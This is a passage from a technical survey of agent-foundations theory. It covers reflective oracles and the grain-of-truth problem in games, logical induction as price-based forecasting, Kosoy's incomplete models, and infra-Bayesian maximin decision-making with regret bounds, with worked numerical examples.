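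This proof does not show how to find an oracle, but Leike and colleagues give a program that approximates one. At stage k, the program chooses answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k), and runs the machines in those questions for k steps to check for contradictions. It then adds one more question and makes the answers more precise. If no extension passes the check, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Each stage has finitely many options, so the program revises each choice only finitely often and its answers converge. But nobody can tell from the output when an answer is close to its final value. Quantities that a program can approximate this way are *limit-computable*.

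### How the class closes

For a fixed reflective oracle, the class of policies that machines with access to it can carry out includes every computable policy. A Bayesian agent that considers the whole class needs to average over its members and then find a best response to that average. In the classes Nachbar studied, the best response was outside the class.

With a prior like Solomonoff's, the averaging step is difficult because, as noted earlier, each prediction is a ratio whose estimates can rise or fall. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a machine that reads its own source code. It uses the oracle to look up the probability it has already given to the history, and takes this as the denominator of the ratio. The resulting rule belongs to the class and gives every history at least as much probability as the weighted average does. The dominance inequality and the bound on prediction errors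 therefore hold for every member of the class.

To find a best response, the agent has to compare the values of its actions. It can calculate each value to any precision, because distant rewards count for little. But if two actions have exactly the same value, no amount of precision will show that they are tied. The agent instead builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability

½ + ½ (value of action A − value of action B),

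and asks the oracle whether this is above ½. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.5, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.6, so the answer is yes and the agent takes A. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but then either action is optimal. The class therefore contains an optimal policy for every environment that machines with the oracle can compute, and a Bayes-optimal policy for a very wide range of priors.

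The class avoids Nachbar's impossibility theorem by violating one of the theorem's assumptions, that every randomizing strategy has a deterministic version in the class. One policy in the class asks the oracle, in round t, which move machine number t is more likely to make, and then makes the other move. Any deterministic policy in the class is machine number n for some n. In round n it makes a move that the oracle-asking policy never makes, so it cannot be a deterministic version of that policy.

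Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, because it concerns games whose payoffs are perturbed by random amounts from a continuous range. Machines with the oracle can compute only countably many payoffs, so with probability one the perturbed game is outside the class. The construction therefore solves the grain-of-truth problem for computable games without contradicting Foster and Young's result.

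### What the agents learn

When the players know the game, the class meets the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. The 2016 paper stated this without proof and claimed that each player must also know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues prove it without that requirement. In any computable repeated game, if each player starts with the class's mixture as its belief about each opponent and plays a best response, play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

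Bayesian agents that do not know the game can fail even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game. The matcher repeats "heads, heads, tails" forever, and the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds, although either agent could win every round by changing its behaviour. Each has a dogmatic prior, like the one described earlier, that stops it from changing, so their play never approaches an equilibrium.

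Thompson samplers do explore. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent uses Thompson sampling over the class of environments that machines with the oracle can compute, then for any ε above zero, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1 over time. This holds in every computable multi-agent environment, even if the agents do not initially know that other agents exist. The policies are also limit-computable. As in the single-agent theorem, value already lost does not count. If an exploratory defection makes an opponent defect forever, defecting from then on is a best response.

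Wyeth and colleagues also require that the prior's weights sum to one and that a machine with the oracle can calculate them to any precision, because a Thompson sampler has to draw a hypothesis at random. Solomonoff's weights sum to less than one, so a sampler that used them directly could never draw a hypothesis in some runs.

### Agents that predict themselves

The same class can contain an agent's model of itself. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI*, an agent that predicts its own future actions, as it would predict anything else, instead of planning them all. It then chooses the current action that looks best given those predictions. Their analysis assumed that the agent's actual policy was one of the policies it considered, but they did not construct a class for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues show that it is true for the class of oracle policies. The argument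 that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as a full planner also relies on a technical condition about situations the agent never reaches, which nobody has established for any class.

Meulemans and colleagues go further and let agents jointly predict their own actions and observations. Joint AIXI does this too, but without a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class that includes all computable universes and gives such agents a grain of truth.

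Agents play differently when they predict their own moves together with everyone else's. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs used earlier. An agent that takes the other's move as fixed will defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. An agent that predicts both moves together expects its copy to make the same move, so it expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. This reasoning follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that an agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken.

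Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to approximate *subjective embedded equilibria*. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. The proof does not guarantee that these beliefs about correlation are correct.

### One oracle for everyone

All these results for groups of agents require the agents to use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each must choose the left or the right side of the road. Each driver's program queries the oracle about which side the other program is more likely to choose, and chooses the same side. An oracle that answers "left" to both is consistent, because both programs then choose left. So is an oracle that answers "right" to both, or one that answers both at random with even odds. If the first driver uses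 a "left" oracle and the second uses a "right" one, they collide, because each oracle correctly describes how the other program would behave with that same oracle, but the other program uses a different one.

In her AXRP interview, Kosoy called the approach "very fragile" because the agents "need to be synced up in advance", which she found a strange assumption. She had made a longer version of this objection before she developed infra-Bayesianism. Realistic agents would need computable substitutes for the oracle, and she expected many different substitutes to exist, with no guarantee for agents that use different ones. She also argued that a shared oracle in effect chooses an equilibrium for every possible game in advance, whereas a realistic theory should explain how agents reach one. She suggested that the problem might go away if someone found a natural family of oracles, each of which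 could be used to compute, at least approximately, what the others compute.

Wyeth and colleagues largely agree, writing that "it is hard to see how" one could justify assuming a shared oracle. They also show that oracles can differ greatly, since any probabilistic rule, however hard to compute, is computable with some reflective oracle. They suggest that sharing an oracle may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to justify for an agent that predicts only itself, because it can use its own oracle for both its self-model and its model of the world. An opponent that uses no oracle also causes no difficulty, because the class contains every computable policy whichever oracle the agent has.

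### Beyond games, and the cost in computation

Kosoy's other main objection was that games are only one case of a more general problem, acting in a world more complex than oneself. She doubted that reflective oracles would help much in other cases. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, offers a partial reply for prediction. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule, so no computable hypothesis describes the whole sequence. Solomonoff's ordinary mixture can fail to learn that the even-numbered bits repeat the ones before them, although a rescaled version learns this.

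Kusum's proof uses a hybrid hypothesis, which predicts the even bits with the repetition rule and copies the mixture's predictions for the odd bits. The mixture belongs to the class, so the hybrid does too. If describing the hybrid takes 20 bits, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the hybrid's by at most 20 bits. Their predictions match on odd bits, and the hybrid has no loss on even bits, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits on the even bits in total. It therefore gives the correct value a probability of one half or less on at most 20 of them, whatever the odd bits are. Kusum extends the argument to rules that give only upper and lower limits on a probability. These results concern prediction, so they do not show that an agent would act well in such a world.

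Kosoy considered the amount of computation her least serious objection, because she thought it plausible that someone could construct bounded versions of the oracle. Limit-computability alone doesn't provide such a version, since it puts no bound on how long the approximation takes. Stopping the approximation after a fixed time yields a computable predictor, to which the diagonal argument applies again.

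The theory's developers mostly present it as a tool for theoretical work. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", though they hope practical methods will follow from the approximation. MIRI expected it to help researchers study games between generally intelligent agents that can model one another. Wyeth and colleagues argue that it gives a Bayesian justification for Nash equilibrium, since players can learn to play an equilibrium even if they start without equilibrium beliefs. Kosoy agreed that reflective oracles show the grain-of-truth problem is not inherently unsolvable, but doubted that developing them further would lead to a complete solution.

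## Logical induction: forecasting without a true hypothesis

Reflective oracles put the truth back into the hypothesis class, but no computer can implement one exactly. A forecaster that runs on a real computer needs a standard it can meet without a true hypothesis. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a standard that treats probabilities as prices and requires that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount. They designed it for logical uncertainty, but the method also works for forecasting observations.

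### Prices and traders

Each day, the forecaster gives every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 represents a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* outputs sentences as it proves them. On day n, for example, it might output every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters.

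A *trader* is a program that decides each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on prices up to and including that day's. It must produce its strategy for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. We value its holdings in every *plausible world*, meaning every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything published so far. A trader *exploits* the prices if the value of its holdings, across all days and plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed loss but can rise without limit. A *logical inductor* is a forecaster whose prices no trader exploits.

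Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever and a trader buys one share a day. Once the deductive process publishes the sentence, the trader gains 0.5 a day, so it exploits the prices. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, a trader can buy ten shares of A at 0.2 and ten of B at 0.3, for a total of 5. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", these shares are worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

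Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued for Bayesian probability on the grounds that rational beliefs should never let a bookmaker guarantee a profit. To meet that demand, a forecaster would have to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, since a bookmaker who knew one more theorem could profit from it. The logical induction criterion weakens the demand by allowing traders some profit and considering only traders with limited computing time.

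### How the algorithm sets prices

The forecaster must choose prices while the traders' orders depend on those same prices. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5" is true if its price is below 0.5, so a trader should buy it then and sell it otherwise. A trader that switches abruptly at 0.5 trades at every price. The diagonal argument relies on the same circularity, which a reflective oracle escapes by randomizing. Garrabrant and colleagues instead require the number of shares a trader buys to vary continuously with the prices. A continuous trader that buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51 must do neither at some price in between.

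The algorithm gives each trader a budget, which limits its losses. It combines the traders into a single "trading firm", considering more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the firm cannot profit. For a single sentence, a rule could raise the price if the firm would buy and lower it if the firm would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some price unchanged. At that price the firm either does not trade, buys at 1 or sells at 0, and it cannot profit in any of these cases. The theorem also covers many sentences at once. A computer can find the prices only approximately, but it can make the errors shrink fast enough that the firm's total gain stays bounded. Since the budgets limit how much the other traders can lose, no single trader can gain without limit either.

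### A world with half a pattern

Suppose the world produces one bit a day. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits come from a calculation that would take the forecaster far too long to run. The deductive process publishes each bit the day after the forecaster has to assign it a probability.

One trader bets only on the even bits. Before each one, it looks at the price p of "the next bit is 0" and buys 1 − p shares. At a price of 0.6, it buys 0.4 shares for 0.24, and the next day they are worth 0.40. In general it gains (1 − p)² on each even bit. Its total gain is

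(1 − p₁)² + (1 − p₂)² + (1 − p₃)² + … ,

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the prices before successive even bits. The trader has only one bet open at a time and never pays more than 0.25 for it, so its possible loss is bounded. If the price were below 0.9 infinitely often, the trader would gain at least 0.01 each time and its winnings would grow without limit. A logical inductor does not allow this, so its price for "the next even bit is 0" must converge to 1.

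To see how the price rises, suppose the only other trader is a sceptic with a budget of 1 that sells p/2 shares before each even bit. The two orders balance when 1 − p = p/2, so the price is 2/3. On each even bit, the first trader buys a third of a share and gains 1/9, while the sceptic loses 1/9. After nine even bits the sceptic has no money left, and the price goes to 1. The real algorithm balances a growing number of traders, but it also relies on traders who bet against a true pattern eventually running out of money.

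The first trader doesn't have to predict the odd bits, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis must assign a probability to every bit. Suppose the odd bits are 1 nine times out of ten, with no other pattern the forecaster can find, and a Bayesian learner considers two hypotheses.

| | Even bits are 0 with probability | Odd bits are 1 with probability | Average log loss per pair of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
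| Second hypothesis | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.682 |

The first hypothesis is exactly right about the even bits, but it loses more on the odd ones. After 1,000 pairs, the odds in favour of the second are typically about 90,000 to 1, and the learner keeps giving each even bit only a 70% chance of being 0. If a market kept the price at 0.7, the even-bits trader would gain 0.09 every time. A third hypothesis that combined the two correct halves would help the Bayesian here, but if the odd bits follow no computable rule, no computable hypothesis describes the whole sequence. Even Solomonoff's mixture can then miss such a pattern. Kusum describes how Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved this by using the mixture's own predictions to set the unconstrained bits.

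Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general version of the even-bits result. If a program can list theorems in polynomial time, a logical inductor's price for the n-th theorem on day n converges to 1, however long the proofs are. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all inputs. The inductor comes to expect one of these outputs for each new input, long before it could run the program.

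Where no such pattern exists, a logical inductor relies on frequencies. The probability it assigns to a very distant digit of π being 7 settles at about 10%, assuming that no polynomial-time strategy can pick out a subsequence of digits in which 7 appears more or less often than that. Under a similar assumption, the probability it assigns to the next odd bit being 1 in the example approaches 0.9.

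The diagonal argument still applies to logical induction because its forecaster is computable, so some sequence always does the opposite of what its prices suggest. For sentences of the form "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.5", Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n converges to 0.5. The forecaster therefore keeps incurring about one bit of log loss on each of these sentences. Anyone who later recalculates the price precisely enough can see which side of 0.5 it was on. The traders cannot profit from these errors because the forecaster uses more computing power than they do, so they cannot compute the price precisely enough in time.

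### Learning sets of distributions

The original definitions need a computable deductive process, so the odd bits in the example must be computable in principle. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) removes this restriction and applies the market method directly to sequences of observations, which may be random. Its *incomplete models* are hypotheses that constrain some features of the world and leave the rest open. Formally, an incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences. For example, the hypothesis "every even bit is 0" is the set of all distributions that give this event probability 1. The model assigns no probabilities to the distributions in the set, a kind of ignorance that economists call *Knightian uncertainty*.

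The main theorem states that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster that converges to every true model on the list. If the true distribution μ is in a model M on the list, and both the forecast and M are updated on the observations so far, the distance from the forecast to the nearest member of M goes to zero with probability one under μ. Several models can be true at once without competing, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis can gain weight only if others lose it. For example, if the list includes both "every even bit is 0" and "each odd bit is 1 with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95", and both are true, the forecast converges to both.

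Kosoy measures the distance between two distributions with the *Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric*. This is roughly the largest difference between the expected payoffs they give to any bet whose payoff is limited in size and changes only gradually between similar sequences. In one version, a difference ten observations ahead counts about a thousandth as much as a difference in the next observation. A bet on the exact long-run share of heads doesn't qualify, because changing the distant future can change its payoff completely. The theorem is therefore weaker than Blackwell and Dubins's, which covers every event, but it covers more than the next observation. Kosoy shows, for example, that when every second bit repeats the one before, the forecast also becomes reliable for a pair any fixed number of steps ahead.

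The proof uses gamblers who bet on the models. Suppose an observation can be 0, 1 or 2, and a model contains every distribution that gives each value a probability of at least 0.1. Kosoy notes that this describes any process seen through a sensor that gives a random reading 30% of the time. If the forecast gives 0 a probability of 0.05, a gambler can buy a share at that price that pays 1 if the next observation is 0. The share is worth at least 0.1 on average under every distribution in the model. Whenever the forecast lies outside the model, a standard theorem about convex sets guarantees that some bet has a positive expected profit under every distribution in the model. As in logical induction, a fixed-point theorem supplies prices at which the gamblers together make no net profit. If the model is true, a forecast that stayed outside it would let the model's gamblers win without limit.

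The sets have to be convex because a bet priced according to a mixture of two distributions cannot profit on average under both of them. Suppose a model allowed a coin to have a bias of only 0.2 or 0.8. At a price of 0.5, buying "heads" loses on average if the bias is 0.2, and selling it loses on average if the bias is 0.8. No bet profits on average in both cases, so betting cannot force the forecast away from 0.5.

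Kosoy calls this setting "partially realizable". The true distribution must belong to some model on the list, but it can be any member of that model, and an adversary who sees the forecasts may choose the observations that the model leaves unconstrained. The forecast only has to reach the model's set of distributions, so a vague model gives a vague result. For example, the set of all distributions always contains the truth, but learning it gives no information.

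### What the guarantees cost

The table compares these approaches with Bayesian forecasting.

| | Bayes mixture | Logical inductor | Forecaster for incomplete models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be available | The true distribution, with positive weight | A polynomial-time trader that can profit from the pattern | A model on the list that contains the true distribution |
| What the forecaster learns | The probability of every next observation | Patterns that such traders can bet on | The constraints in the true models |
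| How fast | Expected sum of squared errors at most ½ ln(1/w) | In the limit, with poor bounds | In the limit, with no stated rate |
| Computation | More than any hypothesis needs | Finite, but impractical | Not analysed |

An asymptotic guarantee allows arbitrarily bad forecasts for any finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could set every price on day 23 to zero, and the forecaster would still be a logical inductor. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because it uses resources inefficiently and converges slowly.

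The choice of polynomial time is also a convention. A logical inductor for traders with shorter running times needs less computation but misses more patterns. *Logical Induction* mentions this trade-off, and the forum post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows how the different versions relate. If we read an ordinary logical inductor's prices only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, they form a logical inductor against traders with exponential time. So a forecaster can resist stronger traders by waiting longer before it answers.

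Some incomplete models set only upper and lower limits on the next bit's probability. Kusum's result for these models does give a rate, though the forecaster needs a reflective oracle. If a K-bit program computes the limits and they are correct, the expected sum of squared distances between the forecast and the permitted range is at most ½ (K + C) ln 2, where C is a constant. For K + C = 20, the forecast is more than 0.1 outside the range at most 693 times on average.

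Kusum's forecaster also has a stronger calibration guarantee. Suppose one unpredictable digit decides whether the next billion sentences are all true or all false. Pricing them all at 0.5 is sensible, but the average error is large by the end of the block. Unless the forecaster learns earlier answers soon enough, Garrabrant and colleagues guarantee only that the average error on such sequences repeatedly comes close to zero. In Kusum's setting, the forecaster sees each bit before it predicts the next, and the average error converges to zero on every sequence.

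Logical induction has no built-in rule for making decisions. An agent could use a logical inductor to estimate the reward from each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. But a bet on an action's result pays out only if the agent takes that action. If the agent stops pulling the better arm of a slot machine, traders that value that arm correctly can no longer profit from it, so the logical induction criterion alone does not force the agent to learn that the arm is better. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes a related design, the Boundedly Rational Inductive Agent, which hands each decision problem to the highest-bidding trader. The paper treats the main results for both designs as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that nobody can consistently beat a market.

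Logical induction might also be used in games between programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that a program like this distinguishes only between finding a proof within its time limit and not finding one. The survey presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements that a program has not yet proved or disproved.

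### Can beliefs change without new observations?

Kosoy and Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, both want a theory that does not assume realizability, but they disagree about what should replace it and debated this in an online discussion of infra-Bayesianism.

Demski defends *radical probabilism*, the view that rational beliefs can change without a Bayesian update on an observation. For example, someone may sleep on a problem and wake up with a firmer opinion without being able to name anything they learned. Similarly, a logical inductor's prices can change because it has had more time to compute. Demski considers such changes rational if beliefs fit together over time. For instance, today's expected value for a quantity should equal the value one expects to assign to it tomorrow. Logical inductors satisfy this condition in the limit. Demski also likes that the logical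 induction criterion describes rational beliefs by which strategies cannot exploit them and leaves open how the reasoner works.

Kosoy asks why an agent should care about traders that may not exist in its environment. In her view, good beliefs matter because they lead to good actions, so the standard for beliefs should follow from the agent's goals and the results it can achieve. If an agent's reward depended only on the odd bits, a wrong price for the even bits would not reduce its reward. She therefore prefers to study learning algorithms with provable regret bounds.

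To handle beliefs that change through thinking, Kosoy proposes treating a computer as part of the agent's environment, an approach she calls *Turing reinforcement learning*. The agent runs programs and observes their outputs. These outputs are evidence, so the agent's beliefs about the physical world appear to change without evidence only if we ignore the computer. Demski agrees that one can describe radical updates as ordinary updates on hidden evidence, but wants a theory that doesn't need to specify where this evidence comes from.

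Demski accepts that the objection about impossible trades identifies a weakness, but replies that reasoning about exploitation has produced many properties that are attractive for other reasons. Garrabrant and colleagues provide some support for this. They designed their algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten other properties they wanted follow from this, including calibration and consistency in the limit. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something important about belief, but it doesn't answer Kosoy's objection, because none of the ten properties concerns choosing actions.

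They also disagree about goals. Suppose an agent wants only that someone press a certain button at some point. Like the agents in MIRI's logical model, it may put off pressing the button forever. Demski argues informally that an agent using a logical inductor would eventually press it, because the inductor would never become certain that a later press will happen. Kosoy wants to see a rigorous theorem and doubts that sensible goals refer to an unlimited future. Demski suspects that human values result from a long process of deliberation and may have no simpler description than that process. Kosoy finds it easy to imagine that people's values are more or less fixed.

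Kosoy says she would be convinced by a theory that kept all the advantages of infra-Bayesianism and allowed more general goals, but she does not think logical induction provides this. Demski agrees that it doesn't, but expects a broader theory to include both. Demski thinks one possibility is a market with separate buying and selling prices, where the gap between them would act like a range of probabilities. Demski did not know which formalism could unify the two approaches.

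## Infra-Bayesianism: hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Kosoy's market forecaster learns hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified, but it only makes predictions. Infra-Bayesianism uses the same kind of hypothesis to choose actions, so the agent needs a way to compare policies when its hypothesis assigns no probabilities to some of the things that affect its reward.

### The worst case as a measure of value

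Each hypothesis is built from credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions. For a coin, a credal set is an interval of biases, such as "heads has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6", and the agent assigns no probabilities to the biases within it. The agent scores each policy by its lowest expected reward over the distributions in the set, then chooses the policy with the highest score. Decision theorists call this rule *maximin*.

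Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), introduces the rule with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. For each urn, people usually value a bet that pays $100 on red as highly as one that pays $100 on black, but they value both bets on the second urn less. A Bayesian's values for the two bets on the second urn must add up to $100, because the probabilities of red and black add up to 1. If the agent's hypothesis is instead the set of all probabilities of red between 0.4 and 0.6, each bet has a worst-case value of $40.

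Requiring the sets to be convex does not affect the agent's choices. The expected reward under a mixture of two distributions lies between the expected rewards under each, so adding mixtures to a set never changes the set's lowest expected reward.

For an agent, a hypothesis M gives a credal set M(a) for each action a. On every round, the world may use any distribution in M(a), and it may vary its choice in response to everything that has happened so far, as an opponent would. The hypothesis's *maximin value* is

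V(M) = max over a of [ min over μ in M(a) of E_μ(reward) ],

where E_μ is the expected value under μ. This is the most that an agent who knew M could be sure of earning per round, on average.

### The guarantee

A learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define its regret against M over T rounds as

T × V(M) − (the learner's lowest expected total reward in any world consistent with M).

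A hypothesis M is true of a world if the world's distribution always lies in the set M gives for the chosen action. If regret grows more slowly than T for every M in the class, the learner's average reward is eventually at least the maximin value of any true hypothesis. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the guarantee applies to each, so the average reward eventually reaches at least the highest of their maximin values.

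In the earlier slot machine example, arm A pays 1 with probability 0.5 and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.9. A Bayesian with two false hypotheses could pull A forever. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent considers these four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Maximin value | True of this machine? |
|---|---|---|
| A pays with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| B pays with probability at least 0.8, A with any | 0.8 | yes |
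| B pays with probability at least 0.5, A with any | 0.5 | yes |
| Each arm pays with any probability | 0 | yes |

None of the hypotheses gives the machine's exact probabilities, but an agent with low regret against all four must eventually earn at least 0.8 a round. It therefore cannot keep pulling A, which earns only 0.5.

The agent can also have a prior over the hypotheses. It then takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages the results using the prior's weights. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* notes that an old result about Bayesian agents carries over. If some learner can bring regret towards zero on every hypothesis in a countable class, so can the policy with the lowest average regret under any prior that gives each hypothesis a positive weight.

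When there are only a few actions, a simple method described by Matolcsi is enough. The agent usually takes the action with the best average result so far and occasionally tries the others, less and less often. If B gives a reward with probability at least 0.8 on every round, its average cannot stay below 0.8, so the agent prefers A only while A's average is even higher. This works even if an opponent knows the method.

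The method does not use the hypotheses, so when there are few actions, credal sets describe the agent's performance without improving it. Kosoy acknowledges that existing algorithms for adversarial bandit problems already cover this case. The hypotheses matter when there are too many actions to try each one.

### Omega's bets

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb uses a betting game to show how a credal set can protect an agent. There are two yes-no questions, and the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely. Omega, the powerful predictor from the earlier example, chooses which question to ask. The other player bets yes, bets no or declines. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. Omega is good at predicting both the answers and the bets.

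Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no influence on the answer and that Omega's choice of question tells him nothing. He expects to gain 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 a round, so he bets. But his planned bets are right on both questions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can ask a question that he will get wrong. Bob's actual average is

0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 a round.

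Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her hypothesis is the set of all joint distributions over the answers and Omega's choice in which the answers are fair, with no limits on how Omega chooses. The set includes a distribution in which Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one. Under that distribution, betting yes on both questions would lose 0.475 a round on average. Any other fixed pair of bets has a similar worst case, while declining always gives 0, so she declines.

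This result assumes that Omega can predict even randomized bets. If Ingrid could flip a coin that Omega couldn't predict, she would win half her bets under every distribution in her set and gain 0.05 a round. Infra-Bayesian theory can rule this out by treating the agent's source of randomness as part of the environment, so that Omega may be able to predict or influence it.

One objection is that a better Bayesian would decline too. Suppose Bob gives a weight of w to the hypothesis that Omega, whenever it can, asks a question he will get wrong. His expected gain from betting is 0.05 − 0.525w, which is negative if w is above 0.095. Each loss multiplies the odds of this hypothesis by 1.5 and each win halves them, so even if w starts at 0.01, in a typical run he stops betting after about 18 rounds, having lost about 8.5 in total.

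Gelb anticipates part of this objection, arguing that Bob must either give up his assumption about causality or accept the losses. If Bob believes his bet has no bearing on the answer, then once Omega has asked a question, he assigns some probability p to the answer being yes. Betting yes is worth 2.1p − 1 to him, and betting no is worth 1.1 − 2.1p. These values sum to 0.1, so one of them is always at least 0.05, and Bob keeps betting no matter what he has learned from his losses. To stop, he needs a hypothesis in which the probability of yes depends on his own bet. Gelb calls this an odd causal structure, but it seems a modest concession, because Omega's predictions do correlate Bob's bets with the answers.

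The example therefore shows that one kind of Bayesian prior fails, not that every Bayesian would lose. Ingrid doesn't need to describe Omega, because her set covers every rule Omega might use to choose a question, including rules far too complex for her to compute. Bob needs a hypothesis that is close enough to Omega's actual rule. But if Omega is harmless and chooses at random, Ingrid earns 0.05 less per round than she could. To avoid this, her class would also need the narrower hypothesis that Omega chooses at random. To have low regret against that hypothesis, she would have to bet at least occasionally to find out whether it was true.

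### Whether the assumption has gone or moved

An infra-Bayesian agent still has no guarantee unless the world is consistent with at least one hypothesis in the class. Appel and Kosoy write that the realizability assumption "becomes much weaker and more realistic" in their framework, not that it disappears.

A designer can always satisfy the weaker assumption by including the set of all distributions as a hypothesis, since that set must contain the true one. But its maximin value is the worst possible reward, so the guarantee is trivial. A useful guarantee needs a set that contains the true distribution and is narrow enough to have a high maximin value. The designer therefore has to ask how informative the best true hypothesis is, whereas a Bayesian designer asks whether the class contains the truth. In agnostic learning, too, the learner always has a guarantee, but it is useless if the class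 contains no good hypothesis.

In an online discussion of credal sets, a commenter asked Kosoy how an agent could justify assigning probabilities to such hypotheses when the truth lies outside its hypothesis space. Kosoy agreed that the truth lies outside, but replied that some non-trivial law in her class is probably "a coarsening of the truth". A *law* is a hypothesis made of credal sets, and it coarsens the truth if it allows what actually happens while leaving some details open. To get a prior over laws, she suggested starting from a prior that favours simple but complete descriptions of the world, which would take too much computation to use, and replacing each description with a law that contains it and takes less computation.

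She also suggested that the prior's weights can express how much the designer cares about regret against each hypothesis, rather than the probability that it is true. Complex hypotheses take longer to learn, so the agent should expect more regret against them, and the designer can give them less weight.

Kosoy's reply explains why the new assumption is easier to meet than the old one. An agent can know that fire burns without being able to model the rest of the universe. However, much of the argument depends on the word "probably". The class must contain a true law that restricts the things that determine the agent's reward, and a non-trivial true law may not do this. Whether the open world has such laws that are simple enough for an agent to use is an empirical question that the theorems do not answer.

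### How much waste a true hypothesis allows

Even when the agent has a true hypothesis, it may behave badly if the world is better than the hypothesis's worst case. In an example from the discussion of Matolcsi's essay, the agent sees either a good observation, with a loss of 0, or a bad one, with a loss of 1, on each round. It also chooses between an action that adds no loss and a wasteful one that adds 0.1, and neither action affects what it sees. Its only hypothesis is the set of all distributions.

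Always taking the free action is optimal under the hypothesis, but so is taking the wasteful action after every good observation and the free action otherwise. In the worst case every observation is bad, so the second policy never wastes anything and loses 1 a round, the same as the first. An opponent could trigger the waste only by showing a good observation, which would save the agent 1 and make it lose 0.1. If half the observations are in fact good, the wasteful policy loses 0.55 a round instead of 0.5, but its regret by the infra-Bayesian definition is still zero.

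In examples like this one, the guarantee limits the agent's waste to the gap between the worst loss its best true hypothesis allows and the loss the world actually imposes. A more informative hypothesis makes this gap smaller. Matolcsi illustrates this with the earlier sequence, whose 1s are at the positions not divisible by any square larger than 1. Suppose a 1 is the bad observation, which occurs at about 60.8% of positions, and the agent has the hypothesis "every position divisible by 4 or 9 has a 0, and the others can have anything".

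| Hypothesis | Share of 1s in the worst case | Waste the guarantee allows per round |
|---|---|---|
| Anything can happen | 100% | 0.392 |
| 0 at multiples of 4 and 9 | 66.7% | 0.059 |
| 0 at multiples of 4, 9 and 25 | 64% | 0.032 |

A policy that always took the wasteful action on this sequence would lose about 0.708 a round, more than the 0.667 that the second hypothesis allows, so an agent with low regret against that hypothesis cannot follow such a policy. A Bayesian whose class contains only exact rules with finitely many hidden states has no corresponding guarantee, since none of its hypotheses fits the sequence. According to Matolcsi, the main hope for infra-Bayesian learning is that a fairly small class of laws could approximate every environment the agent is likely to meet closely enough to exclude serious failures.

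Matolcsi also gives a less encouraging example. An agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and it expects the worst from everything it cannot predict. Then the weather improves and it finds a coin in its pocket. If these surprises are worth more than an unburnt hand, the agent can touch the stove and still do better than its hypothesis guarantees, so its regret bound no longer prevents it from burning itself.

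One possible repair is to add hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove. Matolcsi doubts this would work, because such a hypothesis must specify the period to average over. If the world's good and bad stretches keep getting longer, the average loss will eventually exceed the limit for any fixed period. Averaging over the agent's whole life would make the hypothesis depend on the agent's discount factor, and the agent might have to spend half its life testing it.

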